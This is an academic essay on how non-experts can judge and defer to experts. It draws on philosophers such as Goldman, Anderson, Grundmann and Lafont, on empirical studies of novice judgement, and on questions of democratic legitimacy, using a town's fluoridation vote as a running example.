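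A novice who has verified a few experts can extend her trust to others. If an astronomer has proved reliable, for example, any students she has trained probably have some of her skill, and she can also say which of her colleagues are competent. Goldman's conclusion is still mixed, because novices seldom have access to the records of the experts in front of them. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness's past cases.

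Selection can also produce a misleading record of accuracy. A swindler could write to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. Each week he drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct forecasts and doesn't know about the other 1,023 people. A broadcaster who makes hundreds of startling claims can benefit in a similar way without planning to. Porter suggests that people remember a shocking claim that turned out to be right much better than a dull one, and thinks this helps explain why some listeners believe the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones has been right about many things.

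Residents cannot check claims about fluoride for themselves, as they can check the prediction of an eclipse on the day. Nobody can look at a child and see that she would have scored two points higher on an IQ test if her town had not fluoridated its water. Tooth decay is easier to see, but a parent who notices more cavities after fluoridation ends cannot tell whether sweets caused them. Researchers would have to compare many children in several towns, and residents would then have to decide whether to trust the researchers.

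### Anderson's criteria

Anderson is much more optimistic than Goldman. She wants to show that citizens can judge scientific testimony well enough for democracies to base policy on it, and she thinks they need only a high-school education and access to the web.

Anderson's criteria start with a ladder of expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom. The next rungs are for people with a science degree or a professional qualification in a distant specialty, then scientists with doctorates in other fields, then outsiders with a relevant skill, such as a statistician who checks the statistics, and then scientists with a doctorate in the field itself. The top three rungs are for those who regularly publish research in the field, those whose findings other researchers build on, and those who lead it. She says a person's word should count for more the higher they stand, with the steepest increases in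 the top three rungs.

The next criterion is honesty. Warning signs include conflicts of interest, quoting selectively, persistently misrepresenting opponents, and past misconduct such as faking data. Anderson then asks whether experts answer to their colleagues. Experts fail this test if they avoid peer review, take their ideas to the press before other experts have seen them, or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. She imagines a sceptic who says that there are no intermediate fossils between species. When a palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, the sceptic repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can still notice that the sceptic has not responded to the evidence.

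But Anderson grants that he could have replied that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. This is false, but it has the form of an answer, so a novice using this test could not fault it. Novices can therefore use the test to detect lazy or stubborn speakers more reliably than inventive ones.

Finally, the citizen should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, from reviews of the research, surveys of specialists and statements by bodies such as national academies of science. If they do, she should accept their view even if a few dissent. If they don't, Anderson advises her to suspend judgement.

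She tried the criteria on climate change, using only what a person could find from the first few results of a simple web search. Wikipedia led her to a review of the scientific literature in which 75 per cent of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. She also found a survey in which 97 per cent of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributed significantly to warming, and endorsements from 32 national academies. Her demonstration is convincing for climate change, but experts on that subject agree unusually strongly, and volunteers had already collected the evidence of their agreement on one page.

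### Applying the criteria to fluoride

The ladder would help the resident less, because she first has to decide which question she is asking. On children's IQ, a paediatric dentist may rank below an epidemiologist with no experience in dentistry. The resident would want to know how many of the 140 organisations that shared the dentists' concern about the EPA's plan have members who study the developing brain.

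She learns little from the honesty test. Dentists earn money from treating decay, so when they support fluoridation they are arguing against their most obvious financial interest. But dental organisations have recommended it for decades and would find it embarrassing to have been wrong. The EPA's scientists work for an agency that answers to politicians, some of whom may have taken a side, but neither the potential embarrassment nor the political pressure suggests that anyone is lying.

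The resident learns more from how the experts treat criticism. The EPA's scientists published their methods before their results, so critics could object before anyone knew whom the results would please. The National Toxicology Program revised its report after outside reviewers criticised earlier drafts. The dentists say the EPA is relying on discredited reports, and she can check whether they name specific faults and whether anyone has replied.

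Specialists have not reached a consensus on whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre harms children's IQ, so Anderson advises suspending judgement. This gives the resident reason to be suspicious of anyone at the meeting who claims to be certain, but it does not help her decide how to vote, because the town must either fluoridate its water or not while it waits for the EPA.

### Two respected bodies in Ghana

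Critics reply that applying Anderson's criteria takes far more than schooling and a web search. Few schools teach people to detect plagiarism or faked data, and a reader needs some training to find the right journals and interpret a review of them. Even someone who could do all this would not know how many experts have to agree before there is a consensus.

The critics' main example is a pair of trials planned in Ghana to test two Ebola vaccines. Ghana had no cases, but the disease had struck Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014. Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved the trials and vouched for their safety. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, objected that one of the trials was unsafe and that the country was not ready. It was also concerned about including children. Newspapers accused the authorities of springing the trials on the public, and a rumour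 spread that their real purpose was to infect people with Ebola. Parliament suspended the trials. It approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

Anderson's ladder would not have settled this for an ordinary Ghanaian. The Authority is responsible for regulating clinical trials, which counts in its favour, but the Academy also had members with expertise in trials. Both spoke as institutions, so there were no individual scientists to rank. The information needed for the other tests was not easy to find online, and most people got their news from radio and television. Many people in the rural areas that often host trials have not finished high school.

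Anderson could reply that her criteria do apply here, and imply that non-experts should suspend judgement until the experts agree. But Parliament had to decide yes or no, and so would anyone the researchers asked to volunteer.

Part of the disagreement may also have been about how much risk is acceptable. Avitabile and Demichelis (2024), in *Expanding epistemic public trust*, explain this with an example from the philosophers Irzik and Kurtulmus. Two teaching assistants each tell a teacher that a student has cheated in an exam. One accuses a student only when he is nearly sure, while the other would rather accuse an innocent student than let a cheat escape. Both may be honest and observant, but the teacher should not treat their reports alike.

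Scientists differ over how much evidence of danger justifies a warning. A novice therefore needs to know whether an expert is competent and honest, and also how the expert weighs false alarms against missed dangers, which credentials don't show. Avitabile and Demichelis propose that experts should also support public discussion instead of shutting it down, and they think laypeople can judge experts partly by how they argue in public. When an expert explains why she would accept a small risk, her listeners can disagree with her reasons.

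### Cognitive islands

Goldman's best evidence is visible success, which some fields never produce. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if ordinary adults can recognise its successes, and subtle if they cannot. Aeronautical engineering is obvious, because planes rarely crash. A passenger who cannot follow the equations can still trust the field as a whole, and so has reason to trust the licences it grants. Number theory is subtle, and Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof from machine-generated nonsense.

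Non-experts can't judge a subtle field directly, but they may be able to judge an obvious one that relies on it. Nobody without training can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise another expert. He thinks morality and art are likely examples.

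Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful on a cognitive island, although some philosophers have concluded that it is useless there because the people who need it most cannot find it. A person with fairly good moral judgement can recognise someone whose judgement is a little better, and learn from her. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes his judgement worse, and will then use that worsened judgement to choose the next one. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can trap people who search conscientiously for advice, without laziness or malice, if their judgement is bad to begin with. The worried resident began a similar process when she came to trust a stranger because he confirmed her fears.

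Isolation comes in degrees, and Nguyen suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for a field that outsiders can check only with great difficulty. The philosopher Elijah Millgram's example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Outsiders found out that the experts had judged badly only after losing their money.

Non-experts seem to have only indirect evidence about whether to trust research on low doses of fluoride. The researchers use the same statistical methods as fields with visible successes, which is some reason to trust them, but a parent will never see the effect they are arguing about. Whether a town should add fluoride to everyone's water to protect children's teeth is partly a moral question, and on that part she may have no independent way to tell whose judgement is good. She has more reason to rely on her own judgement about the moral question, but is less likely to find out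 if it is bad.

### Why people reject well-supported science

Many people reject a strong scientific consensus, though few would if judging experts were as easy as Anderson thinks. Anderson attributes this rejection to misleading news coverage, the separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to believe experts whose conclusions suit one's values. She thinks people can judge experts but often aren't inclined to.

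In *Due deference to denialism*, Levy (2017) argues that people who reject climate science or evolution may be judging sources in much the same way as everyone else. Ignorance explains little of why they reject the science. Climate sceptics who know a lot of science are good at saying what climate scientists believe about carbon dioxide, and American conservatives with better reasoning skills are more likely to reject the consensus. Overconfidence can't explain why only some people reject climate science, because people of all kinds are overconfident and overrate individual reasoning compared with group discussion. About 10 per cent of individuals solve one logic puzzle alone, compared with 70 per cent after group discussion, yet people in experiments in several countries greatly underestimated how much groups help.

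Levy argues that people look for signs of competence and goodwill when they decide whom to believe, as even small children do. This is sensible, because it protects them from fools and from people who would exploit them. Shared politics is a reasonable sign of goodwill, since people with the same values will probably want the same things. But once one party has adopted a scientific claim, a scientist who makes that claim sounds like a supporter of that party. A conservative may then see that she is competent but doubt that she is on his side. He defers instead to people who seem both knowledgeable and friendly, and they may have got their views from a lobbyist.

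A liberal who accepts climate science has usually reasoned no better than someone who rejects it. Both defer to people who share their values, but the liberal's chain of informants happens to end with climatologists. Levy thinks liberals could become just as vulnerable to being misled if they lost their trust in science.

The history partly supports him. Anderson reports that in 1998 just under half of both Republicans and Democrats believed that global warming was happening, and that by 2008 41 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats did. The political meaning of the claim had changed in those ten years, while Republicans are unlikely to have become much worse at reasoning.

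Levy's theory competes with an older one. The philosopher Quassim Cassam imagines a man, Oliver, who believes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Cassam thinks the best explanation is a flaw in Oliver's intellectual character, such as gullibility or a closed mind. Porter accepts that such vices explain some cases, but points to research in which people with unorthodox theories gathered and analysed more evidence than people who accepted the official account. This reply only partly succeeds, because someone can collect evidence for years and still be closed-minded if he is critical only of evidence against his view. Timing is a bigger problem for the vice theory, which would have to explain why closed minds produced a partisan gap on climate change in 2008 but not in 1998.

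In Levy's account, people care about shared politics because they want the truth and are looking for honest informants. De Cruz (2020), in *Believing to belong*, argues that they also want to belong, and may accept what their group says for that reason alone. She relies on Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room, who were secretly working with Asch, sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with them on some trials. In interviews afterwards, these participants were confident that the majority had been wrong.

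Asch's participants agreed aloud with something they did not believe, so the experiment is better evidence about what people say than about what they think. The result still fits the economics of voting. A Republican in a Republican town gains almost nothing from being right about the climate, because he cannot change it alone, but he may lose friends if he disagrees with them.

The two theories imply different remedies. If Levy is right, people who reject climate science should be willing to listen to a scientist who is visibly on their side. He cites studies in which conservatives corrected false claims about health-care reform and persuaded people in both parties. If De Cruz is right, a trusted messenger may not be enough unless people can also change their minds without losing their place in their group. Both explanations could be true of the same person, and existing evidence doesn't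 show how much each contributes.

### How novices do when researchers test them

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, note that Goldman's five kinds of evidence closely resemble the cues that people already use, according to Mercier's work on vigilance, such as past performance, majority opinion and whether a speaker has a reason to be careful. But they also found that nobody had systematically studied how novices choose experts. The available experiments each test part of the task.

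Novices seem to be good at judging which kind of expert is relevant to a question. For *Knowing Who Knows* (2016), Bromme and Thomm gave university students texts adapted from articles in *Science* and *Nature* and asked how relevant experts from various disciplines were to each text. The students' judgements were accurate on the whole when compared with publication data on the original articles, and those who knew little science did as well as the others. This suggests that the resident can probably tell that dentists are not the main experts on children's brains. But the students did not have to choose between two experts in the same discipline, or decide whether either was honest.

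Novices judge expertise much less well when they dislike what the expert says. Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans the photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed authors on climate change. When an author said that global warming posed a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When an author with equally strong credentials said that the risk was low, 51 per cent of the first group and 86 per cent of the second agreed that he was such an expert.

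Bovens and Hartmann's model shows that it can be reasonable to trust a source less for saying something one finds improbable. But a person who does this to every expert who disagrees with her cannot learn from experts that she is wrong, so the people who most need Anderson's ladder are the least likely to use it.

People can also be too suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles and more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A campaign that only teaches people to doubt might make them worse at finding good sources.

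Looking up a doubtful claim can backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which Americans judged news articles that professional fact-checkers had also assessed. Searching online made people more likely to believe the false articles, by about a fifth in the first experiment. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. Reliable sources may not have covered a new falsehood yet, so a search for it mostly finds other people repeating it.

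Even reliable results can mislead a searcher. Porter describes how Jones said that the American government had used bombs that turn people gay on its own troops, and told new listeners to search for the phrase "pentagon tested gay bomb". They would have found respectable outlets reporting that the Pentagon had once tried to develop such a weapon. These reports did not show that it had used one, but a listener who had expected to find nothing might still have been impressed.

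In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019) found that professional fact-checkers judged websites by looking up what other people said about the organisations behind them, a technique known as lateral reading. They watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates compare websites. One task was to decide whether the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, was more reliable than the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away from it. All the fact-checkers chose the Academy, compared with half of the historians and a fifth of the students. The fact-checkers soon left each site to look elsewhere, whereas the students tended to stay and judge its appearance and contents.

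Teenagers can learn to tell which online sources deserve trust. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) found that 271 high-school students who had six lessons in lateral reading, or checking what other websites say about a source, improved more at judging the credibility of online material than 228 who had their usual classes. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so some of the difference could have other causes, and students may try harder in a test than they would at home.

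These results don't contradict those of Aslett and colleagues. Someone who searches for a false headline may find only pages by people who believe it, while someone who searches for the publisher's name finds out who the publisher is. Organisations usually last longer than news stories, so reliable sources have had more time to write about them.

Novices can therefore be fairly good at recognising the relevant field, noticing visible successes and, with a little training, finding out who runs a website. They are much worse at telling whether experts who agree have reached their views independently, ranking specialists within a field, and giving a fair hearing to experts whose conclusions their own side rejects. However careful they are, they cannot see a bias that a whole field shares. They also do better when others have already done some of the checking. The fact-checkers could learn who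 the American College of Pediatricians were by lateral reading because journalists and others had investigated the group and published what they found.

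## Is deference compatible with thinking for oneself and with democracy?

Suppose the resident does find a trustworthy source, and it contradicts an opinion she already holds. She could drop her opinion or weigh it against the source's. Both options need defending, because the first requires her to ignore reasons she has, which seems irrational, and the second requires her to use a judgement she knows is worse than the source's. Electorates face a version of the same choice, but it is harder for them because experts in a democracy are supposed to serve the people who defer to them.

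### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the resident should drop her opinion. In her view, once a person recognises someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief replaces that person's own reasons on the question rather than being weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this preemption, an idea Zagzebski adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Grundmann defends a similar view in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021).

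The usual argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose an expert and the resident each judge 100 yes-or-no claims, half of them true. He judges 90 correctly and she judges 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 claims, and he will be right on 36 of those. If she always adopts his view, she will be right 90 times. If she sides with herself in a third of the disagreements, picked at random, she will be right only 80 times. She seems to do best by giving her own judgement no weight.

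Jennifer Lackey replies that the resident could give her own judgement some weight without ever letting it override the expert's. Grundmann thinks this would be cheating, because the weights should reflect how much she trusts herself and the expert, and weights set that way will sometimes let her judgement override his. In his example, an expert gives a claim a probability of 0.55 and a layperson gives it 0.1. She considers him twice as trustworthy as herself, so her weighted average is 0.40 (2/3 × 0.55 + 1/3 × 0.1). The expert thinks the claim is slightly more likely to be true than false, but after consulting him she still thinks it is probably false.

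This shows that averaging can go wrong, but she could use Bayes' rule instead. In the example of the 100 claims, the expert's word has a likelihood ratio of 9 and her own impression has one of 1.5. When they disagree, the odds that he is right are 9/1.5, or 6 to 1, so she should side with him with 86 per cent confidence. When they agree, she can be 93 per cent confident. She is right about 90 of the claims, the same number as if she ignored her own opinion, but she also knows which of his views to hold more firmly.

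The track-record argument therefore works only against people who weigh evidence badly. Michael Huemer more or less concedes this in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), where he grants that an ideal Bayesian would generally expect to benefit from more information. Real people give their own impressions too much weight, so he thinks the small possible gain from including them doesn't justify the risk. This is a good practical argument, but it supports preemption only as a rule of thumb for overconfident people, and Zagzebski claims more for preemption than that.

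Grundmann also has an argument that does not depend on anyone's score. Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, says that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. If someone else does the sum in her head and gets a different answer, she has probably slipped, so her calculation gives her no good reason to disagree with him. Grundmann thinks that laypeople are in this position with experts, provided they can assume that the experts have already considered any evidence the laypeople have. This seems right about disagreement but less convincing about agreement, because getting the same answer should make her a little surer that Bryan did not slip.

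### Huemer's three strategies

Huemer criticises the advice, common in university courses, that students should think controversial issues through for themselves. He imagines a person of ordinary ability who wants to hold true beliefs and avoid false ones. She can adopt the view that most experts hold, suspend judgement, or assess the arguments herself without giving any weight to an expert's endorsement of them.

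If the experts agree, a layperson gains nothing by assessing the arguments and reaching the same conclusion, and if she reaches a different one, she is probably the one who is mistaken. If the experts disagree, people with more knowledge and more time have failed to settle the question, so she is unlikely to settle it and should suspend judgement. Huemer concludes that assessing the arguments oneself is never the best of the three strategies in cases like these.

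He also describes a student who has passed a critical thinking course, studied the nature of morality carefully, and concluded that moral statements do not express beliefs. Few professors would adopt this view on the student's word. But if the student's methods are too unreliable for the professor to trust the result, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

Huemer accepts that people have to think for themselves about most personal decisions, because nobody has published expert opinions on them. He also accepts that a layperson may do better than experts who are so biased that they have not seriously tried to assess the arguments, though she would need evidence that she is less biased than they are. In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya objects that Huemer measures critical thinking only by its reliability, and argues that it is also valuable because it helps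 a person form a "critical identity".

Huemer's advice also works better as a guide to belief than as a guide to voting. He gives gun control as one example of a question on which experts have no consensus. If everyone who took his advice suspended judgement and stayed at home on polling day, the people who ignored the advice would decide the policy. His strategies still require a good deal of thinking, since someone who wants to adopt the experts' majority view first has to work out who the experts are and whether they agree.

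### When an expert seems obviously wrong

Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski thinks the patient may stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey doubts that preemption, the view that an authority's word replaces one's own reasons, permits this, because the patient's reasons for finding the advice absurd are among those supposedly replaced. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, agrees that Zagzebski cannot hold both that the doctor's word replaces the patient's reasons and that the patient may use those reasons to reject the doctor. He compares the patient to someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on the objects in front of her. Once she knows this, their looking red is no evidence that they are red, however vivid the colour.

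His own solution is that the expert's word replaces only the layperson's reasons from within the expert's field. She may still use outside reasons, such as the expert's financial interests, a contradiction in what he says, or the opinions of his colleagues. Peter Duesberg, a well-known molecular biologist, denied that a virus causes AIDS, and his influence on South Africa's government contributed to hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. A layperson could have rejected his view without knowing any virology, because he had published it in leading journals and his colleagues had considered his arguments and rejected them.

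On this version, a layperson may not reject a claim just because it sounds absurd. Lackey thinks the layperson would do better to defer except when she is certain that the expert is wrong. That depends on how often she is right when she feels certain. Suppose the resident feels certain in four of her 42 disagreements with the expert. If she is right in three of them, overruling him in those four cases raises her score from 90 to 92. If she is right in only one, overruling him lowers her score to 88.

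Grundmann expects the second result, citing the psychologist David Dunning's work on how people judge their own competence. People feel sure when they can give reasons, when an answer comes easily, and when it fits what they already believe, but none of these is good evidence that someone who knows little about the subject is right. For example, if 12 metres were added to a rope tied tightly round the equator, most people feel sure that it would still lie almost flat against the ground. In fact it would stand about 1.9 metres clear all the way round (12/2π ≈ 1.9). Grundmann grants that only evidence could settle whether Lackey's rule would help laypeople, but he sees no reason so far to think that it would.

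Certainty may be more useful when the expert is dishonest. Lackey makes this point against both the original and the modified versions of preemption in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). Suppose a doctor abuses a patient and tells her this is standard treatment. Her sense that no treatment should be like this may be the only warning she has while she is in the room. If preemption requires her to set that sense aside because it concerns medicine, the doctor's authority protects him. She could ask other doctors, but perhaps only after he has harmed her.

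Whole institutions can also go wrong. In Stalin's Soviet Union, the official experts on agriculture followed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Grundmann accepts that preemption would have required laypeople to believe them, but doubts that laypeople could have detected the fraud anyway. That doubt seems hasty, because a farmer whose crop failed under Lysenko's methods had evidence that the official experts were ignoring. In Grundmann's own theory, an expert's word replaces a layperson's reasons only if the expert has probably considered them.

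Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, raises a similar problem about ACT UP, a group of American AIDS activists. Although most of its members had no scientific training, they successfully challenged public health officials who were competent but unresponsive to their concerns. One could say that these officials had neglected relevant evidence and so were not authorities in Grundmann's sense. Hicks replies that the theory then gives no guidance in the cases where people most need it.

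The dispute depends partly on what "expert" means. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, distinguishes people who are publicly recognised as experts from people who are in fact reliable. Anyone can find the recognised experts, but deferring to them will sometimes be a mistake. It is good advice to defer to people who are reliable, but the advice is hard to follow because a novice cannot easily tell who they are. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests that people treat those with recognised status as experts unless they have strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. He also thinks Lackey's objections have more force against deferring to a single expert than against deferring to a broad consensus, since it is hard to imagine most of the real experts in a field agreeing on something like the 4,000 pills.

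### Autonomy at one remove

A person who defers can still think for herself by working out whom to trust, which Nguyen calls indirect autonomy in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*. She lacks full direct autonomy, which would require judging all the evidence herself, but Nguyen agrees with Hardwig that nobody can have it completely. If she accepts every claim to authority at face value, she is servile.

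Indirect autonomy also has practical benefits. Someone who believes that egg yolks are bad for her because she trusts nutritionists, and who keeps checking whether they deserve her trust, can change her mind when nutritionists change theirs. She can also decide that they change their minds too often to be worth following. If she had instead memorised the claim from an old textbook, she would go on believing it after nutritionists had changed their minds.

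Nguyen argues that experts' efforts to help people towards direct autonomy by explaining as much as they can may backfire. Suppose a physiotherapist recommends a shoulder exercise, and the patient finds that it works and teaches it to her friends. She understands the exercise but does not know that it makes a certain nerve problem worse. For similar reasons, a laboratory that measures dopamine in blood might serve other scientists better by sending them one number and a list of warnings than by sending all its data. But outsiders will find it harder to catch a laboratory's mistakes if it reveals only its results.

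People also need to know when they are relying on someone else. De Brasi (2018), in *Citizenry incompetence and the epistemic structure of society*, points out that people often mistake experts' knowledge for their own. He argues that citizens can make good use of experts only if they are humble enough to notice the difference.

### Policies that citizens cannot check

A voter who trusts the wrong source helps to decide what happens to everyone, whereas someone who trusts the wrong source about her own diet mostly harms herself. Fuerstein (2012), in *Epistemic Trust and Liberal Justification*, notes that citizens need other people's knowledge to form their opinions and also have to live with policies that result from other people's opinions. Even a voter who knew everything would therefore have reason to worry about what other voters believed. Scientists admit people to their community on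 the basis of training and competence, but a democracy includes everyone who meets the basic conditions of citizenship.

Anderson's optimism about novices was meant to solve a problem that this creates. Responsible governments base policy on the best available science, which most citizens cannot assess. But a policy is democratically legitimate only if citizens can accept it, and they may not believe the science. Officials must then choose between following the experts, which imposes rules on people who see no reason for them, and following public opinion, which may base policy on falsehoods.

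Anderson answers that citizens do not have to assess the science if they can assess the scientists, using criteria such as expertise, honesty and consensus. The experiments on novices suggest that many people apply such criteria unevenly, especially when they dislike the conclusion, and to that extent the problem remains. Winning acceptance through clever advertising would not show that a government had given citizens good reasons.

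Fuerstein relies more on public argument. He thinks trust is especially risky in politics because the stakes are high, the questions are complex, people's values conflict, and speakers can gain a great deal by misleading others. He argues that citizens can reasonably trust one another's claims under these conditions only if speakers have to give their reasons publicly and answer objections. Public reasons can help even people who cannot follow them. A resident who cannot understand the EPA's dose-response model still benefits when the agency publishes it, because a rival toxicologist can understand the model and has a strong incentive to point out any mistake.

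### Citizens choose the aims, experts find the means

Another proposal, from the philosopher Thomas Christiano's "Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens" (2012), is that citizens should choose the aims of policy and leave experts and officials to find the means. Under this arrangement, deferring to an economist about how to reduce unemployment is no more servile than telling a taxi driver where to go and letting him choose the route.

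The proposal fits the way expertise works. Worsnip observes that an economist who knows which policies would maximise national income has no special authority on whether maximising it matters more than equality. An epidemiologist may know how a virus spreads without being an expert on how to weigh infections against lost schooling. Experts who give advice on such trade-offs as if it followed from their science exceed their expertise, and they can make people resent the science too.

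But aims and means can't be fully separated. Citizens often care about the means. The residents of a town might all want healthier teeth and still disagree about whether to fluoridate everyone's water or hand out free toothpaste, because only the toothpaste leaves people a choice. Citizens also need to know what is possible, and what they would have to give up for it, before they can choose their aims sensibly. A voter who puts children's teeth above everything else may change her priorities when she learns that fluoridation now saves about a quarter of a tooth per child.

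Scientists also make value judgments in their work. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, gives the example of epidemiologists who have to decide whether their model should risk overestimating or underestimating infections. This is again the choice between false alarms and missed dangers, and citizens might choose differently.

Christiano recognised that citizens need some assurance that experts are pursuing the aims citizens chose, and he described two safeguards. First, politicians and their advisers understand enough of what experts do to check part of it, and journalists and interest groups can do the same for politicians. Second, the expert community should rule out policies that depend on discredited theories and leave politicians to choose among the rest. These safeguards are sensible, but they make his proposal depend on the people between citizens and experts. If those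 people are incompetent or all share one outlook, citizens may never find out that officials have pursued a different aim from the one they chose.

### Believing experts and following them

Bennett distinguishes believing what experts tell us from doing what they recommend. His main example is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. She believes everything her doctor tells her about the disease and the treatments. He recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and warns her that the chemotherapy will cause months of discomfort. She may reasonably doubt his recommendation if she thinks he has considered only her medical risks and not how much her job matters to her.

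The doctor has to understand the patient's values and base his recommendation on them, but he does not have to share them. Bennett's condition for following an expert's recommendation is that the novice has reason to think the expert has good grounds for believing it fits her values.

Bennett describes three people in the COVID-19 pandemic who accept the scientists' account of the virus but not their recommendations. One thinks that the scientists undervalue personal liberty. Another shares their aim of protecting the health service, but thinks economic damage will harm it more in the long run than a rise in hospital admissions would. A third belongs to an ethnic minority and suspects that an order to work from home suits office workers better than the people she knows.

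This is a problem for Anderson's criteria. Academic qualifications may show that someone understands fluoride, but not that she understands what the people of Two Rivers care about. People who already feel that graduates look down on them may even take a consensus of graduates on what everyone should do as a sign that the experts are thinking only of people like themselves. A politician who asks such people to "follow the science" is asking them to trust the experts' sense of what matters as well as their knowledge, but evidence of expertise supports only trust in their knowledge.

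A doctor can ask her patient what matters to him, but a health agency has to advise millions of people who want different things, so no single recommendation will fit everyone's values. The agency could instead make its advice conditional. For example, it could tell a town how much tooth decay fluoridation is likely to prevent and how certain the evidence is about any effect on IQ, then explain which policy suits which priorities. This advice would be harder to state briefly, but residents could accept the science without feeling that someone had hidden a policy decision in it.

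### Deference that citizens can withdraw

A society in which everyone deferred to experts might make worse decisions than one in which people judged for themselves. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If all 101 instead defer to one expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, each becomes more reliable, but the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time. This is a version of the Condorcet jury theorem, which Worsnip mentions as one reason for caution about deference. The theorem applies only when ordinary people do better than chance and make unrelated mistakes, which they would not if, for example, they had all read the same misleading leaflet.

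Worsnip also reports a more political worry. A totalitarian state that had convinced its citizens that everything it did was wise could hold free elections and win them, but the votes would not express values that were really the citizens' own. The philosopher Han van Wietmarschen argues that some deference also conflicts with citizens' equal opportunity to influence politics. If a thousand people vote as one adviser tells them to, the adviser has something close to a thousand votes.

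Cristina Lafont developed a related objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She accepts that citizens must rely on others but objects to blind deference, in which they have to accept other people's political decisions without any control over them. Her targets include proposals to give binding power to small panels of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue and then vote. Supporters say such a panel thinks as the whole public would if better informed. Lafont replies that its members may change their minds as they deliberate, and people outside it have not heard what persuaded them. An outsider who disagrees with the result has no particular reason to think that the panel's majority reasoned from values like hers.

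Lafont also thinks such shortcuts fail in practice, because policies usually need the cooperation of the people who live under them. A panel might vote to fluoridate a town's water for good reasons, but parents who still think fluoride is poisonous will buy bottled water. In her view, the only way to get better policies that last is to persuade the public.

This sets a high standard. Nobody has time to scrutinise every decision, and persuading millions of people can take years, which a government may not have in an epidemic. In *Critical Elitism* (2017), Alfred Moore offers a less demanding account, in which experts have legitimate authority if citizens can contest it effectively. Citizens can ask who chose the question, what the experts left out, who paid for the work, and whether the findings apply locally, all without repeating the scientists' work. Most people will not contest most decisions,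 but their silence is some evidence of acceptance if they could easily have objected. It is weak evidence where objecting is dangerous, expensive or pointless.

Moore's account fits the history of ACT UP fairly well, but those activists had to learn a lot of the science before officials took them seriously, so contesting expertise without replicating it may be difficult in practice. Allowing such challenges also helps anyone with a reason to delay a decision, since a company that sells a harmful product can ask who paid for a study as easily as a worried parent can.

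### Attacking the speaker

If citizens judge claims partly by their sources, they will argue about the sources. Many theorists of deliberation dislike this. John Rawls warned people not to accuse one another readily of bias or self-interest, and called such accusations "often a declaration of intellectual war". Russell (2019), in *The Contestation of Credibility and the Deliberative Model of Democracy*, agrees that such accusations can divide people, silence those with something to contribute, and crowd out discussion of policy, but argues that they can also be a proper part of deliberation. The organisers of a citizens' panel can vet its sources beforehand, but nobody does this for the public as a whole, so people have to work out together whom to believe.

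In one of his examples, American car manufacturers paid for a 2018 report that questioned the harm done by exhaust fumes and the case for fuel-economy rules. Dave Cooke, a physicist writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that its authors had a long record of working for industry against environmental regulation, and gave examples of studies they had chosen selectively or misrepresented. His reply gave readers who could not check the science useful information about whether to trust the report.

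His other main example, from the same month, is the attacks by conservative commentators on the credibility of students who campaigned for gun control after surviving a shooting that killed 17 people at their school in Parkland, Florida. One commentator wrote that a student, David Hogg, was reciting a script, and another wrote that the emotional parts of adolescents' brains are overdeveloped. Russell thinks even these attacks had an intelligible purpose, since the commentators believed Hogg was an unreliable guide and were trying to reduce his influence.

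The two cases differ in how much the audience needed to trust the speaker. Readers of the car manufacturers' report were relying on its summary of scientific studies, so the writers' honesty mattered a great deal. Hogg was mostly arguing for a policy, and listeners could judge his argument about gun laws without deciding how well a teenager's brain works. An attack on a speaker is most relevant when people are relying on the speaker's word, and most useful when it includes evidence they can check.

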